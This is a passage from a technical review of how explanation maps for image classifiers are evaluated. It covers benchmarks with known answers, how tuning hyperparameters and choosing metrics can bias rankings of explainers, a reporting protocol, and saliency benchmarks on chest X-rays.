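The randomisation test can only show that a map is wrong. To show that a map is right, the researcher has to know where the evidence lies. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a dataset for this purpose, called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two 28×28 blocks stacked in random order. One block holds a 0 or a 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes.

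The trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the square, almost no prediction changed, which confirms that the networks relied on the digit. Yet the gradient maps of a standard ResNet18 and a standard fully connected network marked both the digit and the square. Adversarial training adds images altered to fool the network. Networks of the same designs trained this way had gradient maps that marked only the digit.

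In a control experiment where the digit was always in the top block, the standard networks' gradients marked only that block. This suggests that the original effect occurs because the digit's position varies between images. Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence lies in other images. They prove that it occurs for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. If the evidence can appear in any of the first five of ten positions, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient has the same size at all five, wherever the evidence is in the current image, and is zero at the other five.

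The gradient map is misleading if it is used to tell which block decided the network's output, but the gradient itself may not be wrong. A network that must find digits in either block may well respond to a new stroke in the block without a digit, and a gradient is meant to show such responses.

BlockMNIST has only two classes and an artificial decoy, so Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure on ordinary images. They trained one new network on images that kept only the $k$ percent of pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only the $k$ percent with the smallest:

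$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_k = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A useful map should give a positive difference. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels that the gradient ranked lowest were more informative than those it ranked highest. For adversarially trained ResNets, it was positive. For standard fully connected networks, it was positive on house numbers, but on FashionMNIST the maps did no better than random ones. This evidence is less direct than BlockMNIST's because the new networks may learn from different pixels than the original ones did, but it suggests that the leakage is not limited to stacked digits.

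### Explainers against edge filters

In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues drew the evidence on top of a distracting background, which makes the two harder to tell apart than when the decoy is in a separate block. The class depends on T-shaped and L-shaped figures of four blocks each, and the correct explanation is the set of pixels that the figures cover. The simplest task puts a T near the top left for one class and an L near the bottom right for the other. In a harder task, the figure can appear anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees. In another, both figures are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

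The backgrounds were random noise, the same noise after smoothing, or greyscale ImageNet photographs. One of the scores is precision, which for a figure of 200 pixels is the share of the 200 highest-ranked pixels that lie on the figure. Clark and colleagues compared the 16 explainers with four maps that need no classifier: random numbers, the image itself and two edge filters.

Many explainers often failed to beat these four significantly. On smoothed noise, a Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the explainers in both the moving-figure and matching-figure tasks. Smoothing the noise also lowered the explainers' scores on most tasks.

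The answer key may partly explain these results. On a smooth background, almost all the sharp edges in the image belong to the figure, so an edge filter finds it without solving the task. The key also lists every pixel that carries information, while a network may need only a few of them. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and chose scores that penalise missing pixels less than wrongly marked ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The key also counts a background pixel as wrong even if the network uses it to cancel noise. A low score in XAI-TRIS is therefore good evidence that a map does not locate the informative pixels, but weaker evidence that it misrepresents the network.

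### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether explainers mark what a network has learned or simply whatever stands out. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, shrunk to 128×128 pixels, and a translucent watermark. Some networks were trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped distinguish the two. Others were trained with it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, or with no watermark at all.

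The networks did learn to use the clue. The table gives the probability that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture:

| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Never | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

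If explainers show what a network has learned, the watermark should get far more importance in the first group of networks than in the second. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was there and about 1 when it was not, for all three groups. They then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained:

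| Map | Watermark present or absent | Clue or no clue in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |
| Laplace filter | 39% | 0% |
| The image itself | 51% | 0% |

The first column covers all three groups of networks, and the second compares the networks that saw the watermark mostly on dogs with those that saw it on half of each class. The differences in the second column are statistically significant but too small for anyone to tell from a map whether a network relies on the watermark.

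Storing the same images with high values for dark and low values for bright changed the result for some explainers. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance after the watermark was added, instead of more. Integrated gradients did the same on the networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance. Kindermans and colleagues had found this dependence on encoding on MNIST, and this test found it on photographs. Another experiment changed the lightness of whole images, using 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. Every explainer except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brighter images, regardless of what the network had learned about lightness.

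The numbers are strong evidence against using these maps to detect shortcuts, but they do not show that the maps are unfaithful to the same degree. The watermark was new to the third group of networks, and adding it lowered their accuracy, so it affected their output. A network trained with the watermark on half of each class may also use that area to subtract the watermark from the picture behind it. In both cases, some importance in that area would be correct. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against "dog". Removing the watermark and recording the change in the logit for each image would show how much of the importance is correct.

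They warn that other tests with known answers can reward an explainer for the wrong reasons. If the correct object is also the most conspicuous thing in the image, as an artificial lesion in a scan often is, an explainer that marks conspicuous things will score well. An MNIST digit on a black background is an extreme case.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, obtained a different result with coloured shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one version of their dataset, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the other, some objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, so the background was a clue. The table gives the share of importance that fell on the object:

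| Explainer | Convolutional network, no clue | With clue | Vision transformer, no clue | With clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Gradient × input | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

For the convolutional network, the maps moved to the background when the background became useful, which is unexpected given the watermark study. The clue may have been stronger here, and a background fills much more of the image than a watermark. The result is also less precise. It averages five training runs, and the scores with the clue varied by more than 0.2 between runs. The networks without the clue were right on only 86% and 82% of the images, so what they relied on may differ from the answer key.

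Lee and colleagues avoid that last uncertainty in their other tests by choosing each network's weights by hand. These networks process short lists of numbers instead of images, but each isolates one kind of behaviour that also occurs in image classifiers. In one network, an input of zero carries information, as black pixels can in a digit. Gradient × input had a mean squared error of 11.9 on that network, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had zero error.

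Tests with known answers can also expose faulty software. One handmade network has inputs that add the same amount to every logit and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these inputs no importance, but the version in Captum had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a correction step that Captum applied to softmax outputs, although DeepLIFT's inventors recommend it for logits. Applying the step to the logits reduced the error to zero. A deletion test on VGG16 might have shown only that DeepLIFT performed poorly.

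Handmade networks have a cost, which shows in the test where one input cancels another's effect. In the handmade version, the cancellation switches off a ReLU, and the gradient disappears for both inputs. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data:

| Explainer | Error, handmade network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
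| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |

Sampled Shapley values were clearly best on the handmade network, but the three methods performed about equally well on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so some gradient remains. The right answer is known exactly only for the handmade network, and the ranking of methods there did not hold even for a small network trained on the same task.

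## Tuning explainers and scores to a testbed

Most explainers have hyperparameters, settings the user has to choose, such as the size of an occluding square or the number of noisy copies of an image. A researcher who chooses them by their results on VGG16 may be fitting the explainer to VGG16. Researchers can also design an explainer around one classifier, or pick a score, baseline value or threshold under which the explainer does well. Even without any intent to mislead, these choices can make an explainer outperform others on one testbed but not on the next.

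### The best of twenty settings

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that are in fact equally good, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise. The researcher keeps the setting with the best score, which is probably one that had good luck. The expected maximum of $n$ such draws, in standard deviations above the true value, is

$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

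where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. This gives 1.16 for five settings, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The best of 20 equally good settings therefore looks about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is.

If scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 50 images has a standard deviation of 0.028, and the winning setting gains 0.053 by luck. With 1,000 images it gains 0.012. A competing method that the researcher runs once, at its default setting, gains nothing. The gain is smaller when the researcher tests all settings on the same images, because a difficult image then lowers every setting's score. If any two settings' scores have correlation $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 1.9 to 0.6 standard deviations.

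Using more images does not help if some settings suit one network better than others. Suppose 20 settings have the same average score across many networks, but each setting's score varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best setting on VGG16 then scores 0.056 above its usual score, however many photographs the researcher uses. Detecting this error requires testing on another network, whereas new photographs are enough to reveal the luck in the first example.

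### How far settings move maps and scores

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much common settings matter. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each, on 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly.

One test of occlusion used a picture of a tennis ball on a black 224×224 image. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, occluding squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because covering so little of the ball hardly changed the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the largest squares marked an area bigger than the ball. The right square size depends on the size of the object, which varies from photograph to photograph.

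Another explainer, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for a small area whose blurring removes the class score. Its default settings are 300 steps and a blur radius of 10. On the adversarially trained networks, the search settled within about 10 steps, while on the ordinary networks the maps depended heavily on when it stopped. A larger blur radius made the maps noisier and sparser for the ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more localised for the adversarially trained one. The two networks have the same design, so a setting can fail to carry over even when only the training differs.

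SmoothGrad's maps also changed with the number of noisy copies, which is 50 by default. Raising it to 800 made the maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained one. The extra smoothing made the maps cleaner but the two networks harder to tell apart.

Individual maps' scores also varied. On the ordinary networks, the standard deviation of an image's localisation score across values of a setting averaged about half the mean score. Deletion and insertion scores varied less. Changing the occluding square from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 barely altered the map, but localisation scores still varied by about 10% of their mean.

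The average score over a dataset can be steady even if a user who runs LIME twice on one photograph gets two different maps. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing its random seed, but much of that ratio probably comes from the averaging. Random errors on 1,735 images largely cancel, which shrinks the effect of the seed about 42-fold, whereas a different number of superpixels can shift the scores of most images in the same direction.

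### Settings that belong to one network

Some explainers need different settings on different networks. For LRP on convolutional networks, Klein and colleagues used the ε rule in the fully connected layers and the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, in the convolutional and pooling layers. On transformers, they used the same rule in every layer, one that passes back only positive contributions. For the CAM methods, they used the last convolutional stage of ResNet50 and a normalisation layer in the transformer's last block. They also took absolute values on the transformer, because the maps were sometimes empty otherwise. These adjustments are reasonable, but they make "Grad-CAM" a slightly different procedure on each network.

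A choice made on one network can also fail on another. Pahde and colleagues found that LRP-α2β1 tied for first place on VGG-16 but came last on EfficientNet-B0 after they merged the batch normalisation layers.

*Unifying VXAI* describes a way to choose a setting without looking at a faithfulness score, which is to raise it until the maps stop changing. This works for the number of samples or steps, where more computation brings the map closer to a limit. It doesn't work for the size of an occluding square or the amount of noise in SmoothGrad, because different values produce different explanations rather than better estimates of the same one.

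Another option is to tune every explainer equally hard. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does this on the XAI-TRIS images, whose informative pixels are known. It uses an automatic search to tune each explainer separately for every dataset, task and level of background noise, minimising the distance between the explainer's map and the correct one. This removes the advantage that a new explainer has over competitors left at their default settings. But the correct map is unknown for ordinary photographs, so the results show what each explainer can achieve with ideal settings, which may be much better than what a user gets.

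Such searches can also choose the explainer itself. *o-MEGA* (2025) searches over explainers and their settings together and scores the results on several measures. It works on text, but an image version would be easy to build because Captum, the software it uses, also handles images. Searching hundreds of combinations makes the selection effect larger than in the example with 20 settings, so separate test data matters more.

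### Training an explainer on the score itself

Møller and colleagues' explainer, Ra-NEM, optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly. It trains a separate masking network that takes the classifier's internal feature maps as input and returns an importance value for every pixel. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

For an image with $d$ pixels, let $x_{[k]}$ be the version that keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The insertion area is the average of the class probability over all values of $k$:

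$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} P_c\big(x_{[k]}\big)$$

Computing this for a 224×224 photograph would take 50,176 runs of the classifier, so Ra-NEM estimates it from six random values of $k$ for each training image. For each $k$, it does the following:

1. Add random noise to the importance values and rank the pixels.
2. Keep the top $k$ pixels and replace the others with zero, a blurred copy of the image or noise.
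3. Run the classifier and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Adjust the masking network to raise that probability.

A hard cut between kept and removed pixels has no useful gradient, so the fourth step uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Møller and colleagues trained one masking network per classifier on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested each on 1,000 others. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area for four of the nine explainers they compared.

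| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.395 | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.502 | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.313 | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth on VGG16, where RISE came first. RISE came seventh on ConvNeXt. A paper that tested the methods on VGG16 alone would have recommended RISE and reported Ra-NEM as a failure. Møller and colleagues suggest that the smooth maps of RISE and similar methods suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but not networks that process the image in patches.

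Two of Ra-NEM's three wins are narrow. Its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on the transformer were the only faithfulness differences on those networks that were not significant at the paper's 0.001 level. In five repeated training runs on ResNet50, Ra-NEM scored 0.581 to 0.602, always above RISE's 0.568 but below the 0.607 in the main results. Its score on ResNet50 also depends on the number of random values of $k$ per image. It was 0.520 with one value, which would have put Ra-NEM third, and 0.617 with eight.

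Ra-NEM was trained to optimise the score, so a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Some other results suggest that it learned more than the details of the test. The test uses a blurred image for insertion and zeros for deletion, yet a version trained only with noise replacements scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost as much as the full version. Changing ResNet50's predicted class required deleting 17% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24% in RISE's order. Ra-NEM also passed the randomisation test.

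The evidence for faithfulness is still narrow, since all of these tests except randomisation work by hiding pixels. A masking network could learn to keep pixels that form a recognisable outline against the replaced background, which would raise the probability even if the classifier does not rely on that outline in the full photograph. Training with three kinds of replacement makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A test with a known answer, such as BlockMNIST's digit beside a decoy, would provide more independent evidence.

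*DeepFaith* (2025) derives a single training goal from several faithfulness scores. Its explainer learns from a filtered set of maps produced by existing explainers, and it had the best overall result on 10 scores across 12 tasks. An explainer that does well on 10 scores is less likely to benefit from a quirk of just one. But if the scores share a weakness, such as their reliance on damaged images, training on all of them does not correct it.

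### Choosing the score

A researcher can also favour an explainer without changing it, by choosing which score to report. Klein and colleagues found that faithfulness scores tend to rank explainers higher when they work in a similar way to the score. Occlusion, which covers whole regions of the image, ranked third of 17 on a score that replaces whole regions. It ranked 12th, 15th and 16th on three scores that change the image in small batches of pixels. A paper on an occlusion method could look convincing by reporting only the first score.

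Changing one detail of a score can be enough. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* compares three explainers on MNIST with two common ways of replacing pixels. A lower score is better:

| Explainer | Replaced by random noise | Replaced by blur |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP moves from last place to first. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats the choice as an optimisation problem that a dishonest researcher could solve. If $F$ is a score for which higher is better, the researcher searches the set $A$ of settings that reviewers would accept, and picks the one that most helps the favoured map $e_m$ and hurts the others:

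$$\max_{a \in A}\; F(e_m; a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}; a)$$

A faithfulness score typically lets the user choose how many pixels to remove at a time, what replaces them, how to turn the curve into one number and how to rescale the map. With three accepted options for each, there are 81 versions of the test to search. An honest researcher who tries a few versions and reports the clearest result is doing a smaller search of the same kind. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) therefore counts even unintentional manipulation of scores as a problem.

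*From Flexibility to Manipulation* proposes ranking the explainers across many settings instead of one. Averaging the ranks in the table would give 1.5 for the gradient, 2 for LRP and 2.5 for KernelSHAP, so LRP would come second even though it ranks first in the blur column. The average still depends on which settings the researcher includes. For example, replacing pixels with black may change nothing on MNIST's black background, and including such a setting would only add noise to the ranking.

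### Choosing the threshold

Localisation tests often convert the map into a binary mask by keeping every pixel above some threshold. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, examined the choice of threshold with seven explainers, a ResNet-18 and 500 photographs of skin lesions. The score was intersection over union, the area shared by the mask and the lesion divided by the total area they cover. Aksoy rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 and tried 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

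| Explainer | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranked fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its masks, and so its score, were the same at all three thresholds, while the other explainers' masks shrank as the threshold rose. A researcher could therefore rank LIME above or below XRAI by changing the threshold.

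Aksoy also reports that the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points. That figure compares the area under the curve with the score at a single threshold, so it does not measure a change in rank. Plain integrated gradients has the largest value, even though it came last at all three thresholds. The comparison is also slightly off because the range of thresholds is only 0.9 wide, which by itself turns LIME's constant score of 0.157 into an area of 0.141.

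The area under the curve avoids having to pick one threshold, but it still depends on how the map is rescaled. A single extremely bright pixel pushes all the others towards zero and shrinks the mask at every threshold. Keeping the same share of pixels from every map, such as the top 10%, would avoid this because it depends only on how the pixels rank. With either approach, overlap with a lesion still doesn't measure faithfulness.

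### Evidence that settings carry over

Klein and colleagues had fewer problems with explainer settings than Bansal and colleagues. They chose the settings by looking at maps for five images per dataset, and found that the same values worked on ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite images with minimal adjustment. They then scored expected gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on ImageNet, using three plausible combinations of settings for each. Most scores did not change significantly, but the amount of noise in expected gradients affected robustness and conciseness.

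This is good evidence that modest changes to these three explainers would not overturn their high ranks. It doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because Bansal and colleagues found the largest effects in LIME, occlusion and Meaningful Perturbation, none of which Klein and colleagues checked. Their sample may also have been too small for a real difference to reach significance.

The scores did need adjusting. For the insertion test, Klein and colleagues blurred the starting image with a blur width of 5 on ImageNet, 40 on the satellite images and 120 on the retinal scans. They changed a score's settings when it produced only a few distinct values or barely distinguished the explainers, and finished doing so before looking at any rankings. That order protects against favouring a particular explainer, but a setting that spreads the explainers further apart does not necessarily rank them more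 accurately.

Image classification offers a reason for optimism, because researchers had tuned classifiers on the same test images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked the damage by collecting new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the classifiers hardly changed. ResNet152 stayed in 21st place on ImageNet, and a VGG19 with batch normalisation moved from 43rd to 44th. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy followed a straight line:

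$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

Two classifiers with original accuracies of 90% and 95% would therefore score about 79% and 88% on the new images, so the gap between them grows. If researchers had only fitted later classifiers to the old test images, the gap should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated tuning probably did not cause the drop.

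The result suggests that, with the same network and the same score, a clear ranking of explainers will probably hold on new photographs from the same source. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking will hold on a new network, because Recht and colleagues changed the images but kept each classifier as it was, and an explainer's user usually has a different classifier. Duan and colleagues did change the network, and they found a strong correlation between rankings in only 2 of 18 comparisons.

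Accuracy is also better defined than faithfulness. Researchers score every ImageNet classifier against the same labels with the same rule, so higher accuracy means more correct answers. Explainers have no such labels, and researchers can choose between many versions of the faithfulness score. A ranking of explainers could hold perfectly on new photographs and still reflect something other than faithfulness. The classifiers in the ImageNet comparison also ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, so their order was easy to preserve, whereas many explainers' scores differ by a few hundredths.

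### The case for cheap testbeds

If an explainer needs testing on many networks, part of the work has to take little compute. In *SVEA*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis built a benchmark on MNIST-1D, where each "digit" is a line of 40 numbers. The dataset's generator starts with a 12-point pattern for the digit, then pads, shifts and distorts it and adds noise. The classifier is a convolutional network with 13,960 parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as VGG16, and it classifies 87.7% of the test samples correctly.

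The main test checks whether an explainer can find the pattern. It keeps only the 12 points around the highest value in each map and trains a simple linear classifier on these short pieces. A linear classifier cannot handle patterns whose position varies, so its accuracy on the original data is only 29.7%. If the explainer finds the pattern reliably, the pieces line up and accuracy rises. Accuracy reached 66.4% with RISE, 65.1% with integrated gradients, 47.6% with Grad-CAM and 32.7% with the plain gradient. Training the linear classifier took about 18 seconds on an ordinary processor.

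The test uses only the location of the highest point, so a map could score well with one correct peak and nonsense everywhere else. Sattarzadeh and colleagues also warn that results may change on larger problems. CAM maps become blurrier on deep networks, and RISE becomes slow and spreads importance over the whole image. RISE ranked seventh on ConvNeXt, which supports the warning.

A benchmark like this is more useful for development than for a final ranking. A researcher can use it to find programming errors, discard ideas that fail even on an easy problem, and retrain the classifier dozens of times to see how much a score varies by chance. The large comparisons of explainers did not include this retraining.

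### A protocol for reporting results

The following procedure keeps the cheap development stage and separates it from the final test:

1. **Develop on one testbed.** Use a small network or VGG16, try as many settings as necessary, and record how many. Give the competing explainers the same number of attempts.
2. **Freeze the settings.** This includes the settings of the score: the baseline value, the share of pixels removed, the number of steps, any threshold, and whether the test records logits or probabilities. Where a setting must depend on the network, write down a rule in advance, such as "the last convolutional layer".
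3. **Test on unseen datasets and unseen designs.** Change the dataset with the design fixed, then the design with the dataset fixed, so that a failure has an identifiable cause. An explainer that needs training may train again on each classifier, but with the same training settings.
4. **Score a random map and an edge detector in the same way.** The random map shows what chance achieves, and the edge detector shows what an explainer could achieve by tracing the image without using the classifier.
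5. **Report every result separately.** Give the spread over images and training runs, and the ranking under each reasonable version of the score. If the researcher tunes again on a new testbed, the tuned and untuned results should both appear.

The Ra-NEM results can illustrate the third step. Møller and colleagues published their experiments with training settings on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, so those two can stand in for the development networks. VGG16 and the vision transformer would then be the unseen designs. Ra-NEM ranked fifth of nine on VGG16 and first of eight on the vision transformer.

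## What happened when the methods were used on medical images

Medical scans look very different from the digits and photographs on which researchers developed most explanation methods. Doctors can mark where a disease is visible, so researchers can compare each explanation map with those marks. Most of this work uses chest X-rays and network designs common on ImageNet.

### Explainers against radiologists

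Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven explanation methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained ensembles of 30 networks to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, a lung lesion or a medical device. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which showed how closely experts agree.

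One score was the intersection over union between the reference outline and a mask made by thresholding the map. The other was the hit rate, the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the outline. The two can disagree, as on one X-ray with fluid around the lung, where the intersection over union was only 0.078 but the map still counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients ran on DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4. DeepLIFT, LRP, occlusion and Eigen-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ran only on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that pair with the second group of radiologists. The figures come from their July 2022 version:

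| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse | 5 of 10 findings | 7 of 10 findings |
| Significantly better | 2 of 10 findings | none |
| Average shortfall | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall on lung lesions, the largest | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The comparison favoured Grad-CAM in one respect because it used an ensemble, which localised better than a single network on all ten findings by overlap and on six by hit rate. The hit rate for lung lesions is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 92%.

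The shortfall was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. The abstract of the journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), mentions only size and shape. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied the same kind of benchmark to single networks trained on X-rays from a different hospital. On 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Grad-CAM therefore fell short of radiologists on newly trained networks too.

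Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one of their measures, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as their gaze patterns matched one another. Radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so a map can resemble their gaze without marking the abnormality.

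### Retraining the network

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight explainers on two sets of chest X-rays. One set had outlines of pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung, and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia. They treated each pixel's importance as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the marked area, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. These are some of the results on InceptionV3:

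| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best explainer | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marked areas in other X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the worst explainer | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The map in the third row is the same for every patient and uses neither the X-ray nor the classifier. Only XRAI did significantly better than this map on either set. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in roughly the same position, so a map can get a good localisation score by marking the usual place, much as a blob in the centre of the image overlaps many ImageNet objects.

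The maps from InceptionV3 located the findings better than those from DenseNet-121. Arun and colleagues report each explainer's localisation score only for InceptionV3, so the results do not show whether XRAI would also score highest on DenseNet-121.

They also measured how much a map changes when someone retrains the network (repeatability) or switches to another design (reproducibility). Their measure was SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps. XRAI had the highest repeatability and reproducibility on both sets, but its other SSIM values put this result in doubt:

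| XRAI maps compared | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two trained copies of InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Same X-ray, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Same X-ray, trained and random weights | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Different X-rays, same trained network | 0.631 | 0.646 |

On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same X-ray from two trained copies of a network were hardly more alike than its maps of different patients from one copy. The maps of the same X-ray were even more alike when one of the two networks had random weights. XRAI still passed the repeatability test because Arun and colleagues required an SSIM of only 0.5, and XRAI's maps generally resemble one another. On pneumonia, the two trained copies' maps of the same X-ray were much more alike than maps of different X-rays.

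Their randomisation test used that last row as its threshold, and XRAI failed it on both sets. Some other methods passed or failed narrowly. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation passed by 0.004 and Grad-CAM by 0.005, while the plain gradient failed by 0.011. These margins are too small to separate good explanation methods from bad ones.

Other medical studies found that retraining a network can also change its explanations. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) applied seven explainers to networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. The median correlation between maps from retrained copies of the same network was generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. On CheXpert, *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*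 (2025) found that the maps' overlap with expert outlines varied substantially between five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

Such variation need not be the explainer's fault, because two copies may rely on different parts of the image.

### Differences from ImageNet

**Small and faint findings.** Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's highest point on DenseNet-121 fell inside the marked area for 96% of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training images. It did so for only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining at two hospitals in Vietnam. This fits what Saporta and colleagues found about size and shape. But an enlarged heart is also always in about the same place, so even a map that ignored the image could easily hit it.

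*MedicalPatchNet* (2026) prepared CheXpert images at 1024×1024 pixels, whereas Chapagai and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 320×320, about a tenth as many pixels. DenseNet-121 reduces a 320×320 image to a 10×10 grid, on which Grad-CAM draws its map. Each cell covers 32×32 pixels of that image, equivalent to about 102×102 pixels at 1024×1024. A thin tube or a small lesion fills only part of a cell. This may be why Saporta and colleagues found a hit rate of only 0.357 for medical devices, although the network recognised them almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969.

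**Several findings and few classes.** An X-ray can show several findings at once, so Chapagai and colleagues gave each finding its own yes-or-no output instead of using a softmax. The probability then depends on one logit only:

$$P_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S_c}}, \qquad \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c(1-P_c)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

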